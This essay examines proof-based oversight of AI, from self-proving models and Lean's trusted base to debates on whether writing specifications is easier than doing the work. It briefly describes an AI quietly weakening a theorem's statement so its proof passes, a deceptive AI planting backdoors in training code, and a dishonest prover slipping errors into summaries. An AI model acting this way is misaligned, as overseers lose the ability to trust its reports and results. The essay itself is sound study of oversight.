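# Who writes the verifier? Specification as the human bottleneck in proof-based oversight of AI

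## What a proof-based check takes for granted

Proof-based methods for overseeing AI require an AI system to supply evidence with each answer that a separate program can check. People can then rely on the checker instead of the AI. These methods draw on interactive proofs and formal verification. The theory of interactive proofs, a branch of computer science dating from the 1980s, studies how a weak but careful party can check the claims of a strong and possibly dishonest one. Formal verification uses software to check mathematical proofs, including proofs about programs, step by step.

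Proof-based checks are attractive for AI safety because checking a proof is often much easier than finding one. Once an AI does some kind of work better than any person, nobody can check it by redoing the work, but a small program that people understand could still catch the errors of a system they do not understand.

Somebody still has to state precisely what counts as a correct answer, and that statement is called a *specification*. No proof can show that the specification matches what people wanted, because the proof takes the specification as its starting point. Proof-based oversight therefore depends heavily on how hard it is to write a good specification when the task is new or beyond human ability.

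### Provers and verifiers

In an interactive proof, a *prover* claims an answer and argues for it, and a *verifier* asks questions, reads the replies, and accepts or rejects. The verifier must be a fast program and may choose its questions at random. The prover may have unlimited computing power, may know the verifier's code, and may lie.

Let F be the function that gives the right answer to every input x. Let y be the answer that the prover claims, and let ⟨V, P⟩(x, y) be the verdict of verifier V after its exchange with prover P. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, require two properties of V:

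- *Completeness*: there is an honest prover H such that, for every x, Pr[⟨V, H⟩(x, F(x)) accepts] = 1.
- *Soundness*: for every prover P, every x and every y ≠ F(x), Pr[⟨V, P⟩(x, y) accepts] ≤ s.

The number s is the soundness error, an upper bound on the chance that V accepts a wrong answer. Completeness rules out a program that rejects everything, and soundness rules out one that accepts everything. V must also do less work than H, since otherwise V could compute F(x) without the prover.

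Soundness holds for each input separately, unlike an accuracy figure. Amit and colleagues imagine a student who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. The model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, but the student can't tell from that score whether 42 is correct. With a sound verifier, the student can check this particular answer.

F appears in both formulas because the definition of a verifier begins by fixing a particular F. In the lecture *Self-Proving Models*, Paradise (2026), one of the paper's four authors, points out that in practice F may be known only through a sample of inputs with their right answers. A model can train on such a sample, but nobody can prove V sound for F without first specifying F.

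### Models that learn to prove their answers

The classical theory assumes that a prover exists and does not ask where to get one. Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum proposed to train one. (Their paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference under another title, *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*.) A *self-proving model* first gives its answer y to an input x and then plays the prover's part against a fixed V. Its *verifiability* is the probability that it succeeds:

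ver(θ) = Pr[⟨V, P_θ⟩(x, y) accepts]

Here θ is the model's weights, x is drawn from some distribution of inputs, and y is the model's answer. If the verifiability is at least β, the model answers correctly with probability at least β − s. The verifier accepts the model's answer with probability at least β, and soundness limits the probability that it accepts a wrong answer to at most s, so the probability that it accepts a right answer is at least β − s.

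The model can be trained in two ways. In *transcript learning*, it learns to reproduce, token by token, records in which an honest prover convinced V. In *reinforcement learning from verifier feedback* (RLVF), which needs no honest prover, the model produces its own answers and proofs, the trainer runs V on them, and only the accepted attempts change the weights. The model must already succeed some of the time to learn from RLVF, so transcript learning naturally comes first. Amit and colleagues regard the now widespread training of language models on "verifiable rewards" as an implementation of RLVF.

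They tried both on a very small problem, finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers up to 10,000, with a transformer of 6.3 million parameters. They tested it on 1,000 pairs it had not seen in training.

| Training | Right answer | Accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none given |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then RLVF | 98.9% | 78.3% |
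| Transcript learning with worked steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The paper's text gives 79.3% for the third row. The single RLVF run took four million iterations and more than a month on one graphics processor. The worked steps in the last row are intermediate values from Euclid's algorithm. The researchers placed them before each proof during training. Models trained on only the first few steps still proved answers for some pairs on which the algorithm needs more steps, so they had learned more than how to copy out the arithmetic.

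In the second row, the model was right on nearly every pair but could prove it on about three-fifths of them, so a rejection by V is weak evidence that an answer is wrong. The middle column is available only because anyone can compute a greatest common divisor independently and compare it with the model's answer. On a task that no person can do, only the last column would remain, and its meaning would depend entirely on V.

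Amit and colleagues describe a verifier, V, that someone writes by hand for one task and a human then proves sound, whereas other projects train the verifier too. Amit and colleagues' current methods also need a separate model for each task.

### A sound verifier for the wrong task

Take the numbers 84 and 30. Euclid's algorithm divides with remainder: 84 = 2·30 + 24, then 30 = 1·24 + 6, then 24 = 4·6 with nothing left over. The greatest common divisor is 6. Working backwards through the same steps gives

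6 = 30 − 24 = 30 − (84 − 2·30) = 3·30 − 1·84.

The multipliers 3 and −1 are the whole proof. The prover sends them with the answer 6, and V makes two checks:

1. 6 divides both numbers (84 = 14·6 and 30 = 5·6).
2. 6 = 3·30 − 1·84.

These checks are enough to show that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30. The first establishes that 6 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both also divides 3·30 − 1·84, which is 6, so no common divisor can be larger. A prover who wanted to pass off 2 or 3 as the answer would need multipliers that combine 84 and 30 into that number, and none exist because every such combination is a multiple of 6. The soundness error is therefore zero.

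As Amit and colleagues word it, the test doesn't require a positive answer, so it also accepts −6, which divides both 84 and 30 and equals 84 − 3·30. Adding the condition y > 0 fixes this. The omission probably didn't affect the experiment, because the honest transcripts all had positive answers. Still, it is a gap in a soundness argument a few lines long, about a problem that the Greeks had solved.

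If check 2 is deleted, V accepts 1, 2 and 3 as well as 6. It is then useless as a verifier for the greatest common divisor, but it is a correct verifier for the task "name a common divisor". The paper's definitions extend to tasks with several right answers. Completeness holds because an honest prover always gets through, and soundness holds with s = 0 because no prover can get a wrong answer, such as 4 or 5, accepted. The β − s guarantee therefore applies to the new task as it did to the old one. Training would appear to succeed, and a model that answered 1 to every question would reach a verifiability of 100%, since 1 divides every integer.

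Soundness connects V to F. *Adequacy* is the separate question of whether F is what people had in mind, and neither formula provides any evidence about it. "Common divisor" is a *partial specification* of the intended task, which states one property the right answer must have and omits the rest. People sometimes choose a partial specification deliberately because they need only one property. Here it is an easy mistake to catch, since anyone can try 84 and 30, see V accept 2, and object. But that person already knows that 2 is wrong, and it is less clear who would object when nobody has done the task before.

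### One checker for every formal statement

Writing a new V and a new soundness argument for every task is a lot of work, and as the −6 shows, people get it slightly wrong. A *proof assistant* offers a single checker for every claim that its formal language can express. Leonardo de Moura launched Lean, a prominent proof assistant, at Microsoft Research in 2013. According to Lean's reference manual, the original goal included a small core checker that other people could reimplement independently.

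*Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), explains the mechanism. Every expression in Lean's language has a type. The number 7, for example, has the type "natural number". A proposition is also a type, and a proof of it is an expression of that type. A proof of "A implies B", for instance, is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Lean's *kernel* therefore checks a proof by checking that an expression has its stated type.

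A proof in Lean goes through roughly these steps. A person types a statement, such as that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6, and Lean translates it into the kernel's language. Then a mathematician, an AI, or one of Lean's search programs (which users call tactics) has to find an expression of the right type. The kernel checks the result in the same way whatever its origin, which is why *Trust*, an online guide to what Lean users rely on, says that tactics need no trust. Even if a tactic is enormous and full of bugs, the kernel rejects any bad proof it builds.

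Every proof rests on axioms and definitions. Lean's three standard axioms are, roughly, that equivalent propositions are equal, that things linked by an equivalence relation become equal once the relation is "divided out", and that an element can be picked from any nonempty type. The definitions come mostly from Mathlib, the shared library of Lean mathematics, which in March 2026 held 266,437 theorems and 127,144 definitions from 772 contributors.

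In Lean, the verifier for the greatest common divisor example no longer needs to handle the multipliers. Using them is one way to prove the claim, and the prover has to find it. The kernel also checks the soundness argument. It would have rejected any attempt to prove that the two checks suffice without the condition y > 0, because −6 is a counterexample.

Lean does not catch the deleted check that a common divisor is the *greatest* one. "2 divides 84 and 2 divides 30" is true and easy to prove, so the kernel accepts the proof even if the person who wrote the statement meant to say something about the greatest common divisor. With Lean, people write a statement instead of a checker. This saves work because a statement needs no soundness proof of its own, but it leaves as much room for error about what people meant as before.

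The same thing happens with software. Freer and Subramanian define a toy access-control function that reads a list of decisions and returns "allow" or "deny", and they prove that it returns "deny" if the list contains even one "deny". This is a sensible safety property, but a function that denies every request also satisfies it.

### The trusted base

The *trusted base* is everything that must be right for "the kernel accepted it" to mean what people think it means. For a Lean proof, it includes at least the following.

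- The logic and its axioms. If the rules contradicted one another, every statement would have a proof. One command lists the axioms behind a theorem, and anything beyond the standard three calls for an explanation. The placeholder that lets a user skip part of a proof appears on that list as well.
- The kernel, about 8,000 lines of C++. A bug there could let a false proof through, so people have written other checkers to run beside it. Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, presented a complete one written in Lean itself, which runs 20 to 50% slower than the original and can check all of Mathlib, and he proved parts of the kernel correct. The Kernel Arena on Lean's website compares many more, in Rust, Haskell, C# and even the typesetting language TeX.
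- The software that translates what a person types into the kernel's language. Custom notation can make a statement look like something that it is not.
- The hardware, the operating system and any tools around the kernel.
- Every definition that the statement uses, and every definition that those use in turn.
- The statement.

Lean's manual classes AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as potentially malicious, and it lists "unaligned AI" among the cases that call for its strictest procedure. In that procedure, a person writes the theorem statement in a trusted file. A tool named comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, so that hostile code cannot tamper with the computer. It passes the exported proof to one or more checkers and confirms that the theorem proved is the one in the file. The manual lists the remaining risks. Most are technical: an unsound logic, a flaw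 in comparator, an insecure sandbox, or a bug common to all the checkers. The last is a human error, or a misleading presentation, in the trusted file.

That last item, the statement, differs in kind from the others because every new task needs a new one. The logic, the kernel and the tools are the same for every theorem, so thousands of users test them every day and money spent on them benefits every later proof. Definitions fall in between, because common ones in Mathlib are heavily used while one newly written for a task has not been used at all.

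Even widely used definitions can surprise people. Mathlib has a theorem that the derivative of x^p is p·x^(p−1), with no conditions attached. But when p = 1/2, the function is the square root, which has no derivative at x = 0. The theorem is still true there because both sides are 0: Mathlib's derivative function returns 0 wherever no derivative exists, and 0 to the power −1/2 is 0 by convention. A reader who doesn't know these conventions may believe that the kernel has certified a derivative that doesn't exist. Freer and Subramanian call this kind of use "formally valid but mathematically misleading", and they point to a second version of the theorem that states the condition (x ≠ 0 or p ≥ 1).

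Their remedies are ordinary good practice: reviewing statements and definitions separately from proofs, proving a few simple consequences to see whether they come out as expected, and having somebody other than the author read the statement before anyone puts effort into proving it. All three need a person who knows what results to expect.

Mathematicians already treat the statement and the proof as separate questions. In November 2026 the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib vouched for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. They certified "both the statement and the proof", according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had something to compare the statement against. Two tools confirmed that the theorem matched the version in Mathlib, as IBTimes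 Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported, and Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had already published a formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*.

### Is the remaining work small?

Some evidence suggests that a specification is simpler than the program it describes. Amazon Web Services keeps a Lean model of Cedar, its language for access rules. By Freer and Subramanian's count, the model has 1,700 lines and the production Rust program has 15,700. The model also exposed four bugs that testing had missed. If the model serves as the specification, it is about a ninth the size of the program. But Freer and Subramanian also report that teams at the frontier of formal mathematics routinely have to build new parts of the library before they can even state the theorem they want to prove. Line counts may also be the wrong measure, since the two checks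 for the greatest common divisor fit on two lines and all the difficulty lay in knowing that both were needed.

People who think about AI oversight give three main answers to this question. The first is that stating a task takes far less effort than doing it, so people can keep writing the specifications after AI takes over the work. The second is that, for new or superhuman work, defining what counts as correct takes about as much understanding as the work itself. The third is that AI can also write the verifier, and people need only read and approve it.

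## The view that stating a task is far easier than doing it

The modern form of this view began as a general claim about checking. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022), then at OpenAI, defended the company's plan to have AI systems do alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. One of his five reasons for optimism was that "evaluation is easier than generation". If he is right, people can leave the research to AI and spend their time judging the results.

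He argued mostly from examples. Football spectators can tell who is winning without being able to play. Comparing two smartphones is far easier than building a better one. Companies appraise their staff in a small fraction of the time the jobs take, and would presumably stop if they learned nothing from it. The argument also has a formal version. If P and NP differ, as most computer scientists believe, some problems have solutions that are easier to check than to find.

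Leike's best numbers come from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and that four reviewers spend about 12 hours on it in total. Committees that judged the same papers still agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject, but two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5%. Leike also limits his claim to recognising papers that belong at NeurIPS, which may not be papers that advance knowledge.

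Leike gives exceptions to the claim that judging work is easier than producing it. For example, writing your signature is easier than judging whether a squiggle is your signature. (When he used this example in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a listener pointed out that digital signatures work the other way round, because anyone can verify one but only the holder of a secret key can make one.) Two of his caveats matter more for oversight. An AI trying to deceive its reviewers can produce work that is much harder to judge than honest work, such as training code that plants a backdoor by controlling the random numbers. And if a program might be dangerous to run, reviewers have to judge it by reading alone, and rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

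Leike proposes discarding work that people can't evaluate even with AI help. He considers an AI that designs a drug by predicting its effects on the body but can't explain the prediction. Trials would miss side effects that take many years to appear, so people would have to do without the drug. The policy is reasonable, but it means that weak evaluation makes AI less useful, because people give up some of the superhuman work they wanted from it.

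Leike has held to the principle since, saying on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that it holds "for a lot of tasks that we care about, including alignment research". In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) is more optimistic about alignment than before, but he reports little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks" after his team worked on them for much of 2025. He also notes that today's methods work only while people can still read and understand what the models produce.

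### From checking to specifying

Leike's examples are about judging finished work. A proof-based check also needs the standard in advance, and in many of his examples the standard already exists. Football spectators, for instance, judge a game by rules they didn't write. He comes closest to the proof-based case when he imagines a theorem-proving engine that takes a formal statement, which someone has to supply, and returns a proof or a counterexample for a checker to confirm.

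In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei turned the principle into a forecast that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. He lists five conditions that make a task easy to train on: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks real quality, and solutions can be ranked. Adequacy means roughly that people agree on what is good and that the check tracks it closely, so his law applies once somebody has a good specification.

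Wei also observes that people can make checking easier by preparing in advance. An answer key makes it trivial to mark a mathematics competition, and a good set of tests does the same for a programming exercise. But Keles, whose earlier post on verification Wei recommends, later wrote that easy verification isn't enough as a general principle, because the facts a machine checks depend on who chose them. Two engineers, for example, would not write the same tests for the same system.

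In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) applies this view to formal verification. He expects AI to bring it into ordinary software engineering, because AI is making proofs easier to produce and because he would rather have a proof that AI-written code is correct than review the code. He accepts that "the challenge will move to correctly defining the specification", but he still considers this progress because writing a specification is "vastly easier and quicker" than writing the proof by hand.

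De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, instead writes that a specification is easier to write than "the optimized implementation", the fast program itself. Tegmark, in *Provably Safe AI*, calls the same division of labour "vericoding": a person writes the formal specification, an AI writes the program and the proof, and a small checker verifies the proof.

The case has four premises: a specification is much shorter than the work it specifies, people can judge a short text, proofs are becoming easy to produce, and one specification can be used for many tasks.

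### How long is a specification?

Kleppmann takes his figures from seL4, an operating-system kernel. Such a kernel is the most privileged part of an operating system and is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that the kernel's C code behaves as an *abstract specification* describes. The specification gives the effect of every request that a program can make, but not how the code achieves it. The team also built a prototype in the programming language Haskell, which they rewrote by hand in C for speed.

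| Part of seL4 | Size | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines of Isabelle | about 4 person-months |
| Haskell prototype | 5,700 lines | about 2 person-years |
| C code | 8,700 lines | about 2 person-months |
| Proof | 200,000 lines of Isabelle | about 20 person-years |

Kleppmann calculates that this comes to 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for each line of C. The specification is about a fortieth as long as the proof and took a sixtieth of the time. Even without the nine person-years spent on general tools and libraries, the proof took 33 times as long as the specification, so he is clearly right about this case.

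The specification looks larger when compared with the program. It has more than half as many lines as the C code, although lines of Isabelle and lines of C aren't really comparable. In Isabelle's notation, the C code is 15,000 lines, about three times as long as the specification. For Cedar, the ratio was nine to one. Writing the specification took twice as long as writing the C code, but about a seventh as long as writing the prototype and the C code together.

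The team had already built a limited version of the kernel in Haskell before anyone wrote the abstract specification, so some of what the specifiers knew about correct behaviour must have come from building it. The prototype also settled many details of implementation, so counting all the work on it as specification surely overstates the effort of specifying. On that count, the specification took 28 months and the C only two, but 28 months is still less than an eighth of the time that the proof took.

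Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* reports that the whole seL4 project took about 25 person-years. If an AI had done everything except the abstract specification, people would have been left with four months of work, or a little over 1% of the total. But seL4 was a familiar kind of system. It belongs to the third generation of the L4 family of kernels, and its designers could draw on years of experience with the earlier ones.

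### Can people judge a short text?

In *Proof Assistants in the Age of AI*, de Moura says that someone must read each theorem statement and confirm that it captures what people meant. He calls this "the human contract". He thinks that learning to read formal specifications is much easier than learning to write them, especially in an editor that shows the type of each term and jumps to its definition. He doesn't accept an AI's plain-language summary as a substitute. An error in the summary would mislead the reader exactly where they rely on it, and a dishonest prover would have a strong incentive to introduce one.

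In an experiment by de Moura's colleague Kim Morrison, Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose AI, converted the compression library zlib from C to Lean with little human guidance and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. The proof is 32,000 lines long, according to the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026), while the theorem takes up four lines. The version of the theorem that de Moura first published covered only inputs smaller than one gibibyte. Nobody had asked for this limit, which Claude added because it was enough to finish the proof. In slides from June, Lean's developers (2026) show a newer version in which the user sets the maximum size.

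The size limit is plain from reading the theorem, but what the theorem leaves out is harder to see. A "compressor" and decompressor that both returned every file unchanged would also satisfy it. The evidence that the Lean version does what zlib does is that it passed zlib's existing tests. So even for this very well understood task, the short theorem was a partial specification, and ordinary testing covered part of the rest.

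Experts also make mistakes in specifications. Heiser (2009), a member of the seL4 team, counted about 150 bugs in the specification, 150 in the design and 160 in the C code. The abstract specification had one bug for every 33 lines, even though specialists had written it for use in proofs. The team found many of the problems while attempting proofs. While proving that the Haskell design matched the abstract specification, they made some 300 changes to the specification, about half of them because of bugs in the algorithms or the design.

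De Moura presents it as a strength of proof that a wrong assumption turns into a step nobody can prove. But this works only when the specification demands something false or impossible. If it demands too little, the proof goes through, as it did in the greatest common divisor example after the second check was deleted. Klein and colleagues concede that their proof "does not guarantee that the specification describes the behaviour the user expects". They reply that the specification is simpler to reason about than the code, and that people can write an even more abstract description when they care about one property, as the team did for access control. I think that's a good reply for access control, where people already know what they are worried about.

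How much a reader gets from a short specification also depends on what the reader knows. Congdon, replying to Kleppmann, agrees with his prediction but warns that reviewing an AI-written specification is useless to someone who doesn't know the proof system well enough to find the specification's flaws. Knowledge of the subject matters at least as much. De Moura gives the example of an encryption library whose running time must not depend on the secret key, because an attacker could otherwise work out the key by timing the program. The requirement fits on one line, but a reader who has never heard of timing attacks won't notice if it is missing.

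### Proofs are becoming cheap

The evidence for this premise is good. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, reports that AI can now prove research-level theorems both formally and informally. Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist, verified a safety check in the smart-contract language Move with Claude's help. According to Lean's developers, the work ran to 39,000 lines and took 27 working days, four or five times faster than the estimated five to six months without AI. Sergey still had to supply the new proof strategies. De Moura mentions a mathematician who formalised the prime number theorem with an AI agent in three weeks, where an earlier effort had taken dozens of people more than a year.

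Making proofs easier does not reduce the work of writing specifications. If the proof of seL4 had taken no effort, the specification would still have taken four months, and it would have been a much larger share of the total work. De Moura accepts this and expects specification to become "the core engineering discipline". As Lean's creator, he has a stake in that future, but he openly acknowledges that the zlib result is limited because zlib has a clear published standard and is simpler than a database or a distributed system.

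He also offers a shortcut that is practical when proofs are easy to produce. A slow program that is obviously correct can serve as the specification for a fast one. To specify the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30, for example, one can write a program that starts at 30 and counts down until it reaches a number that divides both. The AI then writes a faster program and proves that the two always give the same result.

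The slow program can specify a task even if it is too slow to use. A short program that searches every possible continuation would define perfect play in chess, though no computer could finish the search. Some superhuman tasks are therefore easy to specify. This method fails when nobody can write down any procedure, however slow, for recognising a right answer. Leike's drug with its unknown side effects looks like such a case.

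### One specification, many uses

De Moura calls each verified component "a permanent public good" because anyone can build on it or replace the code while keeping the guarantees. For example, Microsoft's engineers keep rewriting parts of the cryptographic library SymCrypt for new processors and adapting the proofs to the new code, but the library's specification stays the same.

Reusing a specification spreads the time spent writing it over more uses. Suppose, for illustration, that a specification takes 400 hours to write and each use takes another half hour of review to confirm that the specification fits the case. The average time per use after n uses is then 400/n + 0.5 hours.

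| Uses | Hours per use |
|---|---|
| 1 | 400.5 |
| 10 | 40.5 |
| 100 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 |

If a person could do the task unaided in 40 hours, the specification would pay for itself from the eleventh use. For a single use it would cost ten times as much as the work. It could still be worthwhile if a mistake would be disastrous, or if nobody could do the work at all, which is the situation with superhuman tasks. But a specification for one-off work also gets no help from earlier users. By the thousandth use, 999 others have had a chance to notice that something is wrong. (If none of them did, the same error has of course affected all of them.)

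One-off work is sometimes quick to specify because its terms are already defined. If 380 of the 400 hours go into definitions, and a library already contains them, the new task takes 20.5 hours. Wei's example of a problem for AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for better solutions by guessing and checking, is to find the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of unit size. People need the answer only once, but the task fits in a sentence because everyone knows what a hexagon is.

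Work that needs new concepts has neither advantage, and much of the research that Leike hopes to automate seems to need them. In April 2026 Leike wrote on X that most alignment research "is not very crisp" and that evaluating it takes research taste. In *Alignment is not solved* he suggests writing a rubric for such work, letting the AI optimise against it, and revising it until it is hard to exploit. That may well work, but every revision takes expert time, and the experts must be able to tell when a high-scoring result is bad.

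### What would count against the view

Leike says that if reviewers agreed about NeurIPS papers no more often than chance, he would take it as evidence that alignment research is hard to automate. He adds that people would then be in trouble even without AI, because a researcher who solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else. This is true, but it only shows that people need evaluation to be easy whether or not they use AI.

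The most useful evidence about specifications would be records of working time. A team would log the hours it spent deciding what to prove, including prototypes and false starts, and compare them with the hours experts would need to do the work itself. If the view is right, specification should keep taking far less time than the work as tasks get less familiar. If the two converge, specifications could still be quick to write for compression libraries but take as long as the work in research, where overseers most want to save effort.

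The claim about short texts needs to be tested on readers. Researchers could remove a necessary condition from a formal statement, give the statement to people who know the field, and count how many notice. If readers miss the omission about as often in a four-line theorem as in a long document, brevity does little to help them. The view would also be weaker if teams that could produce proofs with little effort kept having to rewrite their specifications after the checker had accepted the results.

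## The view that specifying a task is as hard as doing it

Critics of the previous view make three separate claims. The first is that a full specification takes as much work as the product it describes. The second is that for most systems, nobody could write a coherent specification however long they worked at it. The third is that people find out what they want only by building something and using it. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a payroll program may have an enormous specification that everyone agrees on. Somebody choosing a refrigerator may not know how to begin writing a specification for it.

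### An argument from 1979

All three claims have roots in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, an attack on program verification by De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979). Their main argument was that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because other mathematicians read the proof, retell it, generalise it and use the result. Nobody would do that for a proof about a program, they argued, because it was long, dull and of no use for any other program, so they thought verification was "bound to fail".

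Their remarks about specifications have held up better. The problem of adequacy is that what people want from a program is informal and the program is formal, so somebody has to get from one to the other by a step that can't itself be formal. They also contrasted textbook algorithms, such as the one for the greatest common divisor, with billing and ticketing software. An algorithm's specification is short and may stay the same for centuries, while a working system's specification is often about as large as the system and changes daily or even hourly. For example, the French national railway's payroll needed more than 3,000 pay rates, with different ones for uphill and downhill.

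De Millo and colleagues also argued that a proof that a program meets its specification is worth something only if people developed the two independently. In practice, when a program fails, programmers either change it to fit the specification or change the specification to fit what they have learned about the program. Claude did something similar when it added a size limit to the zlib theorem, which let it finish the proof.

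Koenig (2014), in *Social Processes and the Design of Programming Languages*, recalls that the paper "ignited a firestorm", and the journal printed a batch of letters about it as *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*. Later events answered part of its argument. The paper argued that nobody could verify a system large and flexible enough for real work, but the seL4 team did so thirty years later. Nobody reads such proofs, but this turned out not to matter much because a proof assistant's small kernel checks them. However, seL4's specification is more than half the size of its C code, which fits what the paper predicted.

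### As much work as the program

In the comments on his post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth gives the example of paying a contractor to write part of an app and getting back a large body of C code. He wants to know whether the code does what he wants and whether it has security holes. Formal verification is meant to answer both questions, but Wentworth expects that stating what he wants in a formal language would take at least as much work as writing the code. He also expects that a security expert would distrust the verifier's assumptions anyway.

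Benjamin Livshits, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, thinks that the formal specification for a messy real-world application is often longer than the application and much harder to write. In *The Specification Spectrum*, he calls this "specification inversion". Programmers who write code by hand work out a specification in their heads as they go, and he suspects that a line of formal specification takes considerably more thought than a line of code.

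Neither of them offers measurements. Kleppmann's figures for seL4 don't refute them, though, because he compares the specification with the proof, while they compare it with the program. The specification looks like much more work next to the program than next to the proof, and the comparison with the program is more relevant to oversight. Without AI, most teams would write the program and never attempt a proof, so the work AI saves them is writing the program.

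The difficulty also depends on the kind of specification. Engineers often write a quick formal description of a design without linking it to the code. *What if the spec doesn't match the code?*, a newsletter on formal methods, says a specification is "much, much harder to write" if it has to generate the code or support a proof about it, because the writer can't be as abstract. Proof-based oversight needs this harder kind, so people who judge by their experience with quick design specifications will underestimate the work.

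There is a limit to how bad this can get. With de Moura's shortcut of using a slow program as the specification, a specification never has to be longer than the simplest program that does the job. Sorting a list is an example. A full specification has two conditions: the output is in order, and it contains exactly the items of the input, each as many times as before. That is about as long as the simplest sorting program and far shorter than the fast ones that people actually use. (It is still easy to leave something out. Livshits includes a sample test for a sorting function that checks only the order, so a function that always returned an empty list would pass.)

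The limit doesn't help much with a billing system full of special cases, because the simplest program that handles them all is more or less the product itself. A team could use the product as its own specification, but then the proof would be trivial and wouldn't show whether the bills are right.

### Systems that nobody can specify

Mike Dodds, a principal scientist at the research company Galois, has spent years helping clients verify software. In *Specifications Don't Exist* (2025), he imagines aliens who will destroy humanity unless it produces a formally verified version of GCC, a widely used compiler, within a year. He thinks people could do it with enough money and mathematicians, because researchers have already verified a compiler. If the aliens asked for a verified web browser instead, nobody would know what to prove. Dodds sees reason to believe that nobody can write a precise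 and coherent specification for a browser, a word processor or even the PDF document format.

He lists five characteristics that the most useful formal specifications tend to have:

- They are mathematically clean, meaning that fairly simple mathematical notions are enough to write them.
- They are easy to reason about, so that people can understand the system by studying the specification.
- They are encapsulated. The system has a clear boundary, and the specification describes what happens there.
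- The system's designers and users broadly agree that it should match the specification.
- They are stable, changing little when the system changes.

Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels (small operating-system kernels such as seL4) fit this description well, and they are also the success stories of formal verification. This weakens the evidence that specifying is easy, because that evidence came from seL4, an access-control language, a compression library and a cryptographic library, all the kind of system that Dodds considers unusually easy to specify.

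PDF is also harder to specify than it looks, even though it has a maintained standard, a huge number of example files and many independent programs that read it. When a file won't open, users blame the program reading it rather than the one that made it, so every PDF reader tries to repair faulty files. Each makes slightly different repairs, so two readers may interpret the same file differently. Dodds reports that in a large collection of PDF files, some are clearly good and some are clearly malicious, but nobody can say which most of them are.

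Galois worked on a formal definition of PDF for several years as part of SafeDocs, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA. It designed a new language, DaeDaLus, for the purpose and worked closely with the PDF Association, which maintains the standard. Dodds is proud of the work, but he says the formal specification didn't describe what real PDF readers do or what Galois thought they should do. He doesn't see a clear way to reach a specification that people would accept.

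The example supports a slightly narrower claim than the essay's title. Somebody could write a coherent definition of PDF by decree and reject every file that breaks the rules, but people haven't agreed on one because it would shut out documents they want to open. Much of that trouble comes from PDF's history, and a new file format could be strict from the start. When AI does new work, there may be no old files to accommodate, so PDF is a better guide to how hard it is to specify existing systems than new ones. Dodds anticipates the suggestion that engineers should start every system with a formal specification, and he doubts that the benefits would usually justify the effort.

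### Learning what to want

When Dodds writes a specification with clients, he asks whether the system should allow some behaviour, and they say they have never thought about it. He explains that allowing it would also mean permitting something else, and they haven't thought about that either. These clients have no specification in mind that a better interviewer could extract. They will form a view when the situation comes up, or they may decide it doesn't matter.

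Some products' flaws become clear only after people have built and sold them, sometimes decades later. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* lists supersonic airliners, zeppelins and hydrogenated vegetable oil as ideas that looked good until then. A specification for a good cooking fat, written before anyone connected hydrogenated oils with heart disease, would have covered taste, price and shelf life. A sound proof that a product met that specification would not have ruled out the risk of heart disease.

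Using a product doesn't always show whether the work on it was done properly. Wentworth describes a company in which 100 workers each make one part of an expensive product that fails if any part is wrong. He makes the backup yellow connector, and the product fails at launch. Even in hindsight, he can't write a test of whether he did his job properly, because he doesn't have enough information to tell which part caused the failure.

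People can learn some things before anyone uses the system, as the seL4 team did by attempting proofs. But attempting a proof can't reveal that users will want something nobody wrote down.

### Refrigerators and the exchange with Christiano

Wentworth wrote his post to explain why he disagrees with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, about handing alignment research over to AI. He guesses that Christiano thinks checking a solution is generally easy. Wentworth thinks it usually isn't, and points to things in his house, such as his keyboard, chair and refrigerator. He expects that if he researched any of them thoroughly, he would usually find flaws that make his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. Buyers don't notice these flaws, so manufacturers have no reason to fix them.

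In the comments, he imagines buying a new refrigerator. He couldn't write a formal test to identify the model that best serves his long-term values, even if the test could include a perfect simulation of him. If an AI gave him a proof that one model was best, he couldn't tell whether its assumptions about his values were right.

Christiano didn't reply. One commenter said that Christiano had gone to work for the US government and withdrawn from public discussion of AI safety. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, wrote the reply about refrigerators that mentions "Paul and I". Shah objects that the claim was only ever that verification is *easier* than generation. He doesn't much care about hidden flaws in a refrigerator unless making a better one from scratch would be easier than noticing them.

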